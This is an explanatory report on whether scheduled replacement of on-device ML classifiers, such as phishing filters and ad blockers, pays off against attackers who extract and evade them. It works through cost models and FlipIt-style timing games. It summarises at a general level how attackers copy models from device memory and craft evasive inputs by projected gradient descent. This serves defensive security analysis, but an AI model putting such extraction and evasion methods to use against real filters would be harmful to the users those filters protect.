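# Re-extracting a deployed model versus retraining it: which side bears the higher cost

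## What rotation is meant to do and which costs are compared

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes. For example, it may label a web page as phishing or harmless, a file as malware or clean, or a face as the phone owner's or someone else's. Most classifiers today are machine-learning models, which get their numerical parameters from training on labelled examples rather than from a programmer. A client-side classifier is a model of this kind that runs on the user's phone or computer instead of on its maker's servers. Chrome's phishing filter, for example, uses models that the browser downloads periodically (Pourmohamad, Wirsz and colleagues, *Deep Dive into Client-Side Anti-Phishing*, 2024).

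Anyone who holds a device with a client-side classifier can copy the model, study it and work out inputs that fool it. One defence is rotation, in which the maker replaces the deployed model on a schedule, whether or not anyone has seen an attack, so that the attacker has to start again. The usual objection is that if a new version costs the defender tens of thousands of dollars and the attacker can break it for a few hundred, frequent replacement seems to hurt the defender more than the attacker. Whether this objection holds depends on which costs one compares, and over what period.

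### Why the model is on the device

Sun, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Mind Your Weight(s)*, a survey of Android apps, list the reasons developers have for putting models on phones. The app works without a network connection, it responds quickly enough for real-time tasks such as live object detection, private data seldom leaves the phone, and the developer's servers have less to compute. Security filters have one more reason. Bawa, Lim and Lu (2025), in *Using AI to stop tech support scams in Chrome*, put the life of the average malicious site at under ten minutes, and they point out that a site can show a security crawler one page and a real visitor another. A model on the device examines the page when the visitor sees it, and in the form the visitor sees. (In the system they describe a server still gives the final verdict, so a developer can move the model to the device without moving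 the whole decision there.)

When a model runs on users' devices, the developer loses control of who can inspect it. Someone attacking a model on a server can only send inputs and read the outputs. That may be enough to train an imitation, but the server's operator can require an account, cap the number of queries and watch for unusual patterns. RAND's *Model Extraction*, a short guide to this kind of attack, rates it as relatively easy where such safeguards are missing. On a device, the attacker gets the parameters themselves and can run a copy on their own machine with no query cap.

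Encrypting the model file offers limited protection because the processor needs the real parameters to compute anything. However strong the encryption, a readable copy has to appear in memory when the model runs. In *SoK*, a systematic review of research on copying models from devices, Nayan, Guo and colleagues (2024) describe a class of attacks that target the model at that moment. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) write in *THEMIS* that the theft of locally stored models is "theoretically unsolvable" without system-level protection. The main candidate is a trusted execution environment, an isolated part of the processor whose memory other software on the device cannot read. Huang and colleagues add that few mobile products use one so far.

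NIST (2025), the US standards institute, applies "model extraction" to any attack that aims to get information about a model, including attacks that only send queries. Extraction from a client-side classifier is narrower and means obtaining the model's parameters or rules from the device or software that holds them. An evasion attack alters an input so that the classifier gives the wrong answer, for instance by changing a phishing page until it scores below the filter's warning threshold. NIST would class an attacker who has the parameters but not the training data as "gray-box", somewhere between full knowledge and none, while much of the research literature calls the same attacker "white-box". The difference matters little for evasion, because an attacker can search for a fooling input using only the parameters.

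### The attacker's cycle and the defender's

The attacker works through four steps. The first is to obtain the new version, usually by downloading the app or letting an ordinary device fetch its update. The second is to extract the model, either by finding its file or by copying the decrypted model from memory. In this step the attacker also has to recover how the app prepares its inputs, since the model may be unusable without that information.

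The third step is to make evasion attacks against the copy. *Post-breach Recovery* (Shan, Ding and colleagues, 2022) summarises a standard method, projected gradient descent. The attacker calculates how a small change to each part of the input would move the model towards the wanted wrong answer, shifts the input a little in that direction and repeats, trimming the total change each time to keep it within a fixed limit. The attacker does all of this in private and can fail as often as they like; RAND compares the stolen copy to a "training range". In the last step, the attacker uses the result by putting the page online or sending out the file. A break consists of extracting a given version and making evasion attacks that work on it (the second and third steps).

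The defender also has four things to do: collect and label data, train, validate, and ship. Shipping includes converting the model into a compact format for phones and delivering it, either inside the app or as a separate download. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) replaced one model with another in every possible pairing and counted the inputs on which the old model had withstood attack and the new one did not. Even when the new model was more robust overall, the figure was roughly 2% to 6%. The defender therefore has to test every new version before sending it out, even one trained with more care. That version must work acceptably for every user, while the attacker may need only one kind of input that gets through.

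Rotation is meant to cut the attacker's cycle short. It is a form of what security researchers call moving target defence. *Toward Proactive, Adaptive Defense* (Cho, Sharma and colleagues, 2019), a survey of such defences, starts from the premise that nobody can make a system perfectly secure. The defender therefore keeps changing the system, so that attacks cost more and the attacker's earlier work loses its value. *Moving Target Defense for Deep Visual Sensing against Adversarial Examples* (2019) objects that a static defence "grants attackers the advantage of time". Cho and colleagues reduce the design of a moving target defence to choosing what to move, how to move it and when. In rotation, the defender moves the model by installing a new version at fixed intervals.

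Some defenses replace a model in response to events rather than at a fixed interval. Shan and colleagues retire a model once its owner detects that it has leaked, as do Ding, Bhagoji and colleagues (2024) in *Towards Scalable and Robust Model Versioning*. Their setting is a breached server, where intrusion detection and access logs may reveal the theft. In *Morphence-2.0* (2022), a pool of models expires after answering a set number of queries. Neither rule works well for a client-side classifier, because the attacker copies the model on hardware the defender does not control and sends trial queries to the copy, where the defender cannot count them. The argument for a fixed interval is that a defender who waits for evidence will often see it only when users are already losing money.

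### Costs paid once and costs paid for every version

Both cycles include some one-time work. The first time, the attacker has to learn where the app keeps its model, write a program to extract it, reconstruct how the app prepares inputs, and build a search for inputs that fool the model. If the next version arrives in the same format, the attacker reruns the same programs. E stands for the cost of the first break and e for the cost of each later one.

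The defender's costs divide in the same way, though the line is harder to draw. R is the cost of training, validating and shipping one new version, and it should include only what the defender has to repeat. Data is difficult to classify. Shan and colleagues cite a collection of 10,015 skin-lesion images that took 20 years to assemble. A defender who can train every version on the same collection pays for it once, so it does not belong in R. If each version needs fresh data, R could be enormous. Ding and colleagues designed their method to address this problem by producing many versions from a single training set.

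The comparison depends on time as well as money, because a break takes time to develop and earns or destroys value only while it works. The break delay d is the number of days between a version's release and the first working attack on it. The rotation period T is the number of days between releases. While a working attack exists, the defender loses D per day and the attacker takes in A per day. The figures below are assumptions chosen for easy arithmetic, not measurements of any real product.

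| Symbol | Meaning | Assumed value |
|---|---|---|
| R | defender's cost to train, validate and ship one new version | $50,000 |
| E | attacker's cost of the first break | $40,000 |
| e | attacker's cost of breaking each later version | $500 |
| D | defender's loss per day while a working attack exists | $10,000 |
| A | attacker's income per day while a working attack exists | $200 |
| d | days from a version's release to the first working attack on it | 2 |
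| T | days between one version and the next | the defender's choice |

D is deliberately much larger than A in this example because a fraud can cost its victims and the company far more than the criminal keeps, counting refunds, support staff, clean-up and users who leave. D also depends on whose losses the defender counts. A company that gives its filter away might estimate a low D if it counts only its own losses, and a high D if it includes its users' losses.

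The claim that rotation is a losing strategy for the defender rests on a comparison of spending alone. After n versions, the defender has paid nR, and an attacker who has broken every version has paid E + (n − 1)e. For one version, that is $50,000 against $40,000. For ten, it is $500,000 against $44,500. As n grows, the attacker's average cost per version falls towards $500, and the ratio of the defender's spending to the attacker's approaches 100 to 1.

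Suppose the defender releases a version on day 0, the first working attack appears on day d = 2, and the replacement arrives on day T = 30. The attack then works for T − d = 28 days. The attacker takes in $5,600 over that period, minus $500 for a later break. The defender loses $280,000 to the attack and pays $50,000 for the version. These figures assume that the old attack stops working everywhere on day 30. In practice, rotation is weaker because attacks on an old version often succeed on the new one, as Ding and colleagues stress, and because some devices update late.

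### From dollars to days

Comparing R with e directly is odd because each side bears only its own cost. The defender wants to know whether a new version saves more than it costs, and the attacker wants to know whether a break will earn back what it cost. Dividing each cost by the matching daily amount expresses both in days.

For the defender, R/D = $50,000 / $10,000 = 5 days, so an extra release pays for itself if it prevents more than five days of a working attack. For the attacker, e/A = $500 / $200 = 2.5 days, so after the first break, the attacker recovers the cost of a later one once the attack has worked for two and a half days.

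The hundredfold gap in dollars has become a twofold gap in days. The reason is that the defender's daily stake is fifty times the attacker's:

(R/D) / (e/A) = (R/e) × (A/D) = 100 × 1/50 = 2.

The order can even reverse. If D were $100,000 a day and nothing else changed, R/D would be half a day, well under the attacker's 2.5, even though breaking a version would still cost a hundredth as much as making one. None of this proves that rotation is worthwhile, because a release must actually prevent those days of attack as well as cost less than they would. But it does show that the ratio of e to R leaves out how much a day of attack matters to each side.

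For the first break, E/A is 200 days, so an attacker starting from nothing needs 200 days of working attacks to recover $40,000, before counting the later breaks. At 28 working days per version, that attacker doesn't make a net profit until the eighth version. Someone unsure whether the business will last that long might never begin. But once the attacker has spent E, it is a sunk cost, and the decision whether to break the next version depends only on e.

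There are three answers to whether an e far below R is enough for the attacker. The first is yes, because if breaking a version costs much less than making one, the attacker can keep up indefinitely and a faster schedule only raises the defender's costs. The second is no, because the defender should weigh R against the losses that a release prevents, while the attacker weighs e against the income from a break, so rotation can be worthwhile even when breaking is far cheaper. The third is that the schedule matters less than what changes between versions, and a new version helps only if it makes the attacker's knowledge useless, so that the next break costs close to E again.

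## The view that rotation fails because breaking a version is cheaper than making one

The case against rotation begins with the attacker's ability to reuse some of what they learned from breaking the first version, even after the parameters change. The defender can reuse a training pipeline too, but still has to pay to train, test and deliver every version.

### A year of weekly versions

Suppose the defender in the running example ships a new version every week for a year, and the attacker breaks all 52. The attacker pays 40,000 + 51 × 500 = $65,500. The defender pays 52 × 50,000 = $2.6 million, about forty times as much. Switching to daily versions in the hope of wearing the attacker down would raise the attacker's total to $222,000 and the defender's to $18.25 million.

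The cost of the first break comes to about $770 per version when spread over 52 versions. Over five years of weekly releases, it would be about $150 per version, less than a third of e. It would be higher if the defender changed the file format or the way the app prepares inputs, because the attacker would then have to pay part of E again.

The result doesn't depend much on the exact value of e. If a later break cost $5,000, ten times the assumed figure, the attacker would pay $295,000 for the year, still about a ninth of the defender's bill. The two bills would match only if e were roughly $50,000, about the cost of making a version.

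Some experimental evidence supports a low e. In *Generating Adversarial Malware Examples for Black-Box Attacks Based on GAN* (2017), a program that disguises malware took much less time to adapt to an updated detector than to train initially. This compares only training time, and the attacker did not have to extract anything.

The argument also predates client-side models. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014) describes a "reactive arms race" in which the attacker studies a classifier and changes the inputs, the designer retrains on the new attacks, and the cycle repeats indefinitely. It objects that retraining on past attacks does not anticipate the next one. Scheduled rotation changes when the defender retrains, but a new version trained in the same way on the same kind of data may be no better prepared.

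### Ad blockers that recognise ads by sight

Tramèr, Dupré and colleagues (2018), in *AdVersarial*, make this argument about classifiers that run on users' machines. They studied perceptual ad blockers, which recognise ads by their appearance instead of by web addresses or page code. Publishers had long evaded ordinary ad blockers by rewriting their page code, which users never see. Supporters of the perceptual approach expected it to stop this evasion, because changing how an ad looks should spoil it for viewers.

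Tramèr and colleagues attacked seven visual classifiers and evaded all of them, with success rates of 95% to 100%, by changing ads, or the page around them, too slightly for a person to notice. The attacker has the easier task. A publisher can download the ad blocker and prepare attacks offline against the exact model that users run. The ad blocker has to decide in real time on ordinary hardware, and it fails if it misses ads or breaks the page by blocking other content. Tramèr and colleagues call this "essentially the worst threat model for visual classifiers".

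For one of their attacks, they computed a faint pattern from 200 screenshots of news sites and laid it over whole pages as a nearly transparent mask. The 20-kilobyte mask hid every ad in 20 test screenshots from sites not used to make it. Any publisher could copy it, so the effort of one break can be spread over many websites as well as many versions.

They also considered whether the ad blocker could keep up by retraining on the attacks that publishers deploy. They answered that training "has a much higher cost than the attack generation" and that the retrained model would probably still fail against new kinds of alteration. The first claim is that R exceeds e. They give no figure for either cost, and they mean retraining after an attack, not scheduled replacement.

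One of the seven classifiers came from Percival, an ad blocker built into the Chromium browser. Its developers replied in *Percival* (2019) that their R is tiny. Adjusting the model takes nine minutes on a single graphics processor, and the file is only 1.7 megabytes, so users can download new versions often. The developers also trained another network, MobileNetV2, on the data they already had, and it correctly classified all the altered images that Tramèr and colleagues had made for the old model. They accept that someone with enough time and skill might make images that fool many versions at once, but they argue that frequent updates still make evasion harder and force attackers "to play catch-up every time".

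This reply is more convincing about R than about e. It is a counterexample to the assumption that a new version must take a lot of time or money to make, although the nine minutes cover only training, not testing. But the altered images were designed for the old network, so their failure against the new one shows that an old attack can stop working, not how long a new attack would take. Tramèr and colleagues had described their attacks on classifiers of this type as very simple, and a publisher could rerun the same method on the new file. Retraining and attacking may both take little effort in this case, and neither group measured which takes less.

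Later work has tried to reduce R further. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025) proposes a way to update a deployed model quickly when a new type of attack appears, while keeping its resistance to earlier ones. A recent result also favours the defender. In *NetGuise* (2026), which disguises network traffic to get it past a censor's classifier, evasion succeeded less and less often as both sides repeatedly retrained. But the evader trained against a stand-in model, whereas the attacker of a client-side classifier has a copy of the real one.

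### FlipIt, a game of hidden moves

Comparing what each side spends leaves out what it gains. *FlipIt* (van Dijk, Juels and colleagues, 2013) describes a game that includes both, in which a defender and an attacker compete for control of one resource, such as a password or a server. Either player can take control at any time by paying a fixed cost. Moves are hidden, so a player learns who was in control only by making a move. Each player's payoff is the fraction of time spent in control minus the average cost of their moves per unit of time.

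When the game is applied to rotation, the defender moves by shipping a version and the attacker moves by breaking one. The attacker is in control while a working attack exists, and the defender is in control otherwise. Move costs are measured in days of control, so they equal the break-even times from the running example, k0 = R/D = 5 days for the defender and k1 = e/A = 2.5 days for the attacker.

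The simplest way to play is periodically, with a fixed interval between moves and a random starting time. Let α0 be the number of moves the defender makes per day and α1 the number the attacker makes, and suppose the attacker moves at least as often. In the gap between two attacker moves, the defender moves with probability α0/α1. That move falls at a random point in the gap, so on average the defender then holds control for half of the gap. Overall the defender is in control for α0/(2α1) of the time, which gives these payoffs:

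defender: α0/(2α1) − k0·α0

attacker: 1 − α0/(2α1) − k1·α1

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of rates at which neither player can gain by changing only their own. The first theorem in the paper gives the equilibrium for every combination of costs. When the defender's moves cost more than the attacker's (k0 > k1), the rates are

α0 = k1/(2·k0²) and α1 = 1/(2·k0).

These rates follow from the payoffs. The defender's payoff is α0(1/(2α1) − k0). If the attacker moves less often than once every 2·k0 days, the factor in parentheses is positive and the defender gains by moving faster. If the attacker moves more often, the factor is negative and the defender does best to stop. The defender therefore has no reason to change its rate only when α1 = 1/(2·k0). The attacker has no reason to change its rate only when the control gained by moving slightly faster equals the added cost, which requires α0/(2α1²)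 = k1. Substituting the attacker's rate gives α0 = k1/(2·k0²).

At these rates, the defender is in control for α0/(2α1) = k1/(2·k0) of the time and spends k0·α0, which is also k1/(2·k0). The defender's net payoff is therefore zero whenever k0 is larger than k1, and the attacker's is 1 − k1/k0.

With k0 = 5 and k1 = 2.5, the defender ships a version every 20 days and the attacker makes a break every 10 days. The defender is in control 25% of the time, which prevents an average of $2,500 of losses a day. Shipping a $50,000 version every 20 days also costs $2,500 a day, so the defender would do just as well by never shipping a new version. The attacker is in control 75% of the time, takes in $150 a day, spends $50 and keeps $100.

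This is a stronger argument against rotation than the comparison of bills, because the defender gains nothing even when the losses that rotation prevents are counted. The game is simplified, though. Breaks take effect at once, and half of the attacker's moves in this example are wasted because the defender has not shipped anything since the last one. A real attacker can see updates arrive and would skip those moves. The cost k1 also excludes E, so the result applies to an attacker who has already paid for the first break. At $100 a day, a newcomer would need 400 days to recover $40,000.

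### Rotating fast enough to drive the attacker out

In the game, the defender also seems able to deter the attacker by rotating so fast that breaking a version costs the attacker more than it earns. If the defender moves more often than once every 2·k1 days, an attacker who moves at a random point between rotations holds control for less than k1 days on average. That is less than the move cost, so the attacker's best response is to stop playing.

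In the example, 2·k1 is five days. Shipping a $50,000 version slightly more often than that drives the attacker away, but it costs slightly more than $10,000 a day. The entire loss the defender was trying to prevent, D, is $10,000 a day, so the defender is no better off than if the attack had run unopposed. The defender gains from deterring an attacker who cannot see the updates only if k0 is less than 2·k1, and here the two are equal.

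The defender can do a little better by announcing a slow schedule and keeping to it. van Dijk and colleagues work out the best rate for such a defender when the attacker knows the rate and responds to it. With the example's costs, the defender should ship once every 80 days, and the attacker then makes a break once every 20. The defender is in control 12.5% of the time and spends half of what that control is worth, which leaves about $625 a day. The attacker keeps $150 a day. Random intervals give similar results. They also tested random schedules against an attacker who learns the time of the last update with every move. At this ratio of costs, the best one they found left the defender with about 8% of the value of full control and the attacker with about 75%.

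With these numbers, the defender does best by rotating rarely, for a small return. Van Dijk and colleagues recommend fast play only for a defender whose moves are cheap, such as changing passwords or restoring virtual machines (software copies of a computer that an operator can replace with a clean image). That advice is a poor fit for a classifier that costs $50,000 per version.

### Why the gap in dollars does not settle it

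The defender does badly in the example because five days is more than two and a half. The game never compares $50,000 with $500. Bowers, van Dijk and colleagues write in *Defending Against the Unknown Enemy*, which applies FlipIt to practical problems, that "benefit is normalized with respect to the value of being in control". Raising D or lowering R shortens k0, which can change who comes out ahead.

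The table below applies the equilibrium formulas to four cases, with payoffs given as percentages of each side's own daily stake. The attacker's figures are the same in every case, so k1 stays at 2.5 days. When k0 is below k1, the roles in the theorem swap, and the defender nets 1 − k0/k1 while the attacker nets zero.

| R | D per day | R/e | k0 in days | Defender ships every | Defender in control | Defender's net payoff | Attacker's net payoff |
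|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | $10,000 | 100 | 5 | 20 days | 25% | 0% | 50% |
| $25,000 | $10,000 | 50 | 2.5 | 5 days | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| $12,500 | $10,000 | 25 | 1.25 | 5 days | 75% | 50% | 0% |
| $50,000 | $100,000 | 100 | 0.5 | 5 days | 90% | 80% | 0% |

In the third case, a version costs 25 times as much as a break, yet the defender is in control three quarters of the time and keeps half of D. In the last case, the ratio is a hundred to one, as in the first, but the defender does even better because each day of attack costs ten times as much.

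In an example from Bowers and colleagues, a company has 10,000 keys that control access to employees' documents. Replacing them all costs about $10,000, or $1 per key, and an attack that steals them all costs the same. A stolen key costs the company about $200 a year but earns the thief only about $4, because leaked documents sell for much less than the harm they do. A full replacement therefore costs the company less than two days of losses from stolen keys, while the attacker must hold the keys for three months to recover the cost of an attack. If the company replaces its keys slightly more often than every three months, at about $4 per key per year, even an attacker who sees every replacement has nothing to gain.

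The amounts at stake are rough assumptions (the $200 comes from an estimate of what companies spend on each stolen credit-card record), but there is plenty of room for error. If replacing a key cost $10 instead of $1, each full replacement would cost the company ten times as much as the attack. Replacing the keys every three months would then cost $40 per key per year, to prevent a loss of $200.

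## The view that rotation can pay even when breaking is cheaper

The company in the last example gains from replacing its keys even when a full replacement costs ten times as much as stealing them. The same reasoning can support rotating a classifier. On this view, each release gives the defender time while the attacker builds a new attack, and the attacker then has only until the next release to recover e. Rotation is worthwhile whenever the time gained is worth more to the defender than R, however small e is compared with R.

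FlipIt is a poor guide to how long a release delays an attacker, because its moves are hidden and its breaks are instant. An attacker of a client-side classifier receives every update on their own device and then needs d days to break it. The model below includes both the visible updates and the delay. It is an original simplification and has not been published, though it resembles several published games.

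### The days before each break

Suppose the attacker sees each release and starts work on it immediately, and the next release disables the attack completely. Suppose also that the attacker keeps attacking whether or not it is profitable.

In each period of T days, the defender pays R for the version and loses D on each of the T − d days when the attack works. The defender's cost per day is therefore

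R/T + D(T − d)/T = D + (R − D·d)/T.

The first term on the right, D, is the defender's daily loss without rotation. The second term is how much rotation raises or lowers that loss. Its sign depends only on whether R is larger than D·d, the loss that one release prevents while the attacker is still working on it. T changes the size of the term but not its sign.

If R is above D·d, each release costs more than the damage it prevents, so the defender should never rotate. If R is below D·d, each release saves more than it costs, so the defender should release more often until T = d. At that rate, each version is replaced just as the attack on it is ready, so the defender loses nothing to attacks and pays R/d a day. Releasing any faster only adds expense.

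In the running example, D·d is $20,000, below the $50,000 cost of a version. Rotating every 30 days costs the defender $11,000 a day in total, $1,000 more than leaving the attack alone. Weekly rotation costs about $14,300 a day. Rotating every two days stops the attack but costs $25,000 a day. If a version cost only $10,000, the two-day schedule would cost $5,000 a day and save half of D.

### Making a break unprofitable

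An attacker who wants money will give up before the defender reaches T = d. Each break costs e and brings in A(T − d), so the attacker makes a profit only if

T > d + e/A.

If the rotation period is shorter than this threshold, the attacker is better off not attacking. In the running example, the threshold is 2 + 2.5 = 4.5 days.

Once the attacker has left, the defender pays for new versions and loses nothing else. The cheapest schedule that keeps the attacker away is the slowest one that still works, just under d + e/A days, and it costs about R/(d + e/A) a day. That is less than D when

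R/D < d + e/A.

This inequality is the break-even condition for deterrence. Its right side is the longest rotation period that leaves the attacker no profit, and the defender's break-even time, R/D, must be shorter. Deterrence is cheaper than outrunning the attacker because the defender can wait an extra e/A days between versions.

The table applies the condition to three cases. R, D and A have the same values as in the running example, so R/D is 5 days in each case.

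| Case | d | e | d + e/A | Daily cost of deterrence | Compared with losing $10,000 a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running example | 2 days | $500 | 4.5 days | $11,111 | $1,111 worse |
| Costlier break | 2 days | $800 | 6 days | $8,333 | $1,667 better |
| Fast, cheap break | 0.1 day | $20 | 0.2 day | $250,000 | $240,000 worse |

In the running example, rotation narrowly fails to pay. Adding $300 to the cost of a break reverses the result, even though a version still costs more than 60 times as much as a break. In the third case, the attacker has automated most of the work. To deter that attacker, the defender would have to ship a new version about every five hours, which is worthwhile only if R is below $2,000. A low e does hurt the defender here, because the attacker recovers the cost of a break within hours.

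A small error about the attacker can be expensive. Suppose the defender believes that e is $800 and ships a new version every 5.5 days, leaving a margin below the six-day threshold. If the belief is right, this costs $9,091 a day. If e is really $600, the threshold is five days and the attacker stays. The defender then pays for the new versions and is still attacked for 3.5 days out of every 5.5, which costs about $15,455 a day in total. This schedule beats doing nothing only if the defender is more than about 86% sure it will drive the attacker out.

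Newcomers are easier to deter because they still have to pay E. Someone who plans to attack for one year must recover an extra E − e = $39,500 from that year's profits. In the running example, this person stays out if the defender rotates at least once every 9.8 days or so, which costs the defender around $5,100 a day. Rotation can therefore deter a new attacker even where driving out an established one costs too much. The saving shrinks as the newcomer's planned attack gets longer. For a five-year attack, the defender must rotate about every five days, and almost none of the saving remains.

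### Why the two stakes matter

Multiplying the break-even condition by D gives the most that the defender can afford to pay for a version:

R < D·d + e·(D/A).

In the running example this is $20,000 + 50 × $500 = $45,000. Each dollar added to the attacker's cost, e, raises the affordable R by D/A, or $50. This is because an attacker who earns little from each day of harm needs many days to recover a small expense, and the defender saves D on each of those days. If D and A were equal, a dollar added to e would raise the affordable R by one dollar.

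A larger user base can also favour the defender. Suppose the classifier protects twice as many people, so that D and A both double. The attacker now recovers e in 1.25 days instead of 2.5, so the defender has to rotate every 3.25 days instead of every 4.5. That costs about $15,400 a day but prevents losses of $20,000 a day. Rotation now pays because the break delay is still two days, and each of those days is worth twice as much. This assumes the larger prize does not lead the attacker to hire more people and break versions faster.

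### Visible updates and hidden moves

With visible updates, the threshold for deterrence is d + e/A days, compared with 2e/A days in FlipIt. When d is near zero, the threshold with visible updates is about half as long, because an attacker who sees the update can start at once and benefit for nearly the whole period instead of half of it on average.

Van Dijk and colleagues describe this problem for a defender who moves on a fixed schedule against an opponent who learns when the last move took place. The opponent can move right after the defender and hold control most of the time. If breaks in the running example took effect at once, the defender would have to ship an update every 2.5 days to deter an attacker who sees updates, instead of every five days for one who does not. The defender's daily cost would rise from $10,000 to $20,000.

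A longer break delay, d, offsets this disadvantage. When updates are visible, the defender has to rotate faster than in FlipIt only if d is shorter than e/A. At d = 2 the defender would rotate every 4.5 days instead of every five, and at d = 3 it could wait 5.5 days.

*A Game-Theoretic Framework for the Virtual Machines Migration Timing Problem* (2018) questions the assumption that an attacker starts right after every move by the defender, since the attacker would have to fully observe the defender. The objection is weaker for a client-side classifier, because an attacker with an ordinary device can check for a new model file every hour.

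Random timing also stops helping the defender when the attacker can see every release. Van Dijk and colleagues found that random intervals help a defender against an opponent who learns the time of the last move, because they make the next move harder to predict. An attacker who sees every release doesn't need to predict the next one, so random timing only gives that attacker some longer periods to exploit. If releases come every four days and a break takes two, the attack works for two days per version and earns $400, less than the $500 cost of a break. If the defender instead waits either one day or seven, with equal chances, the average period is still four days. The attack then works for either zero days or five, an average of 2.5, so the attacker earns $500 per version and breaks even.

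### When some breaks take longer than others

Laszka, Johnson and Grossklags (2013), in *Mitigation of Targeted and Non-Targeted Covert Attacks as a Timing Game*, proved a more general version of this result. In their game, the attacker sees every move the defender makes, but the defender never learns whether an attack has succeeded. A move by the defender ends any attack, including one still in progress. The time an attack takes follows an exponential distribution, so its chance of succeeding in the next hour is the same however long the attacker has been working.

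They found that the defender does best to move at equal intervals or not at all. Against equal intervals, the attacker does best either to start immediately after each move, since waiting only loses time, or never to attack. In this report's terms, their condition for the defender to give up is that R/D is at least as long as the average break delay. The simple model has the same cut-off, where R equals D·d.

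Above that cut-off, however, the best schedule depends on whether the time to break a version varies. If every break takes exactly d days, the defender can avoid all losses by replacing the model on day d. If the time varies, some attacks succeed within hours and others would take a week, so no affordable schedule avoids every loss. Suppose a version costs $10,000, a break loses $10,000 a day, and a persistent attacker needs two days on average. In the game of Laszka and colleagues, the defender's best interval is then about 3.4 days, and the total cost is about $8,100 a day. If every break took exactly two days, the cost would be $5,000 a day, so the variation removes more than half of what rotation saves.

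Laszka and colleagues also give a numerical example in which the value of the resource rises. At low values, the defender leaves it unprotected and the attacker takes everything. Once the value is high enough to make defence worthwhile, the defender starts to move and the attacker's payoff drops sharply, so a more valuable target can be less profitable to attack.

*FlipLeakage* (Farhang and Grossklags, 2016) studied an attacker who gains something before the attack is complete, as a spy might by collecting documents while working towards full access. Completing the attack brings a one-time benefit and then further benefits at a steady rate. The attacker can see the defender's resets, which are only partly effective because the attacker keeps a random share of the control gained before each one.

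In one of their examples, a full compromise takes 3.3 units of time on average. The defender's best interval between resets is 0.87 units if a reset costs the equivalent of 0.2 units of full control, and 1.47 units if it costs 0.4. At a cost of 0.7, the defender's best option is to give up. They also varied the attacker's speed while holding the cost of a reset at 0.3. As compromise became quicker, the defender reset more often, until compromise was so quick that resetting was no longer worthwhile.

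The simple model has a similar pattern. When it is worth rotating before the attack succeeds, the best rotation period is d, so it shortens as d does, until D·d falls below R and the defender should stop rotating. R determines only whether to rotate in this model, because the first d days of a version are entirely safe and each later day brings the same loss. In *FlipLeakage*, by contrast, a higher R gradually lengthens the best interval, because losses begin as soon as the attack does and the attack can succeed at any time.

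The defender also gives up much sooner in *FlipLeakage*. With the same average time to compromise, a defender in the game of Laszka and colleagues would keep moving until a move cost 3.3 units of control, several times the cost at which Farhang and Grossklags' defender stops. Early leakage and incomplete resets account for the difference, since each makes a reset less valuable. Early leakage describes attacks on a classifier poorly, because a half-finished evasion attack normally gains the attacker nothing. Incomplete resets fit better, since some attacks on an old version still work on the new one.

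### Why the attacker has to believe the schedule

Deterrence has a weakness that the break-even condition doesn't account for. If the attacker leaves, the defender can save money by ending the rotation, but then the attacker comes back and the defender has to start again. Laszka and colleagues show that their game has no equilibrium in such cases, so one side can always gain by changing its strategy.

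*Defending Against Stealthy Attacks on Multiple Nodes with Limited Resources* (Zhang, Zheng and Shroff, 2015) analyses a closely related game with a fixed break delay. In every equilibrium, the defender's rotation interval is at least d + e/A, the same threshold as in the simple model. If the attacker can choose to attack only some of the defender's versions, an equilibrium always exists. Neither side has a reason to change when the attacker breaks a fraction R/(D·d) of the versions and the defender rotates every d + e/A days.

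If a version costs $10,000 and the other values stay as in the running example, the attacker breaks half of the versions and the defender rotates every 4.5 days. The defender spends $2,222 a day on new versions and loses $2,778 a day to attacks, for a total of $5,000. If the defender could convince the attacker that releases would continue just under 4.5 days apart, there would be no attacks and the defender would pay only about $2,222 a day.

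Zhang and colleagues therefore study a second game in which the defender commits to a public schedule before the attacker responds. Commitment can leave the defender better off because it makes deterrence possible. A defender with several systems and a limited number of moves may do best to deter attacks on some systems, move often enough to limit the damage on others and leave the rest alone. Their model always sets the attacker's gain equal to the defender's loss, so D equals A, and the fiftyfold leverage of the running example does not arise. Giving each side its own stake leaves the threshold formula unchanged.

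Software companies keep public schedules. Farhang and Grossklags looked at Microsoft's security updates from March 2015 to March 2016 and found only two dates outside the usual monthly cycle. Oracle released its critical patches every quarter. A company can therefore commit to a schedule, though a month is much longer than the 4.5 days required in the running example.

A schedule is also more credible if the defender has another reason to keep it. Laszka and colleagues add to the game a crowd of untargeted attackers, who pick victims from a very large pool and so do not react to any one defender's moves. If the crowd does enough harm, the defender will keep moving even after the targeted attacker has left. If those moves are also frequent enough to make a targeted attack unprofitable, the game has a stable outcome in which the targeted attacker never returns. Retraining that the maker would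 do anyway, to keep up with new kinds of input, could make a schedule credible in the same way.

### Several attackers and changing stakes

The simple model has one attacker. When several work independently, the defender is protected only until the first one succeeds. If ten attackers each need two days on average, and their times are exponentially distributed, the first succeeds after 0.2 days on average. For rotation to pay, a defender who cannot deter them would then need R below D × 0.2 = $2,000, instead of $20,000.

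Competition among attackers can also help the defender. If the ten attackers divide the same $200 a day equally, each earns $20 and needs an attack to keep working for 25 days to recover $500. Most of them would leave, and the number who stay would depend on how they share the income. Attackers who share a single break avoid this problem because they can also divide its cost.

*BG-FlipIn* (2025) is one of a group of models that add an insider to FlipIt. In an earlier one, the insider sells information that makes attacks cheaper. For a classifier, the insider might be an employee who reveals how the next version will differ. The attacker could then start before the release, which would shorten d as well as lower e.

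The model also treats a dollar today and a dollar next year as equal. Merlevede, Grossklags and colleagues drop this assumption from FlipIt in *Exponential Discounting in Security Games of Timing*. They find that discounting always makes the defender move less often, because each side pays for a move immediately and collects the benefit later. Discounting can also explain why attackers leave some unprotected systems alone, because the gains may be too small or too distant to justify the initial cost. At ordinary interest rates, discounting hardly affects a decision about the next five days. It affects E more, since a newcomer in the running example needs many months to recover the initial cost.

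Changes in D and A within a year probably matter more. For example, most of the losses that a filter for fake tax-refund pages prevents might fall within a few weeks. If D rose above about $11,100 a day during those weeks while the attacker's income stayed the same, deterrence would pay only then. If the attacker's income rose and D did not, the threshold would shorten and deterrence would become more expensive.

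There is little evidence on how well such games describe real attackers. In another paper, *When to Invest in Security?* (2017), Farhang and Grossklags write that they knew of no earlier research connecting the timing of real security incidents with games of this kind. A defender can use the theory to choose which quantities to measure, but has to get the values from the actual product and its attackers.

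### Attackers who are not after money

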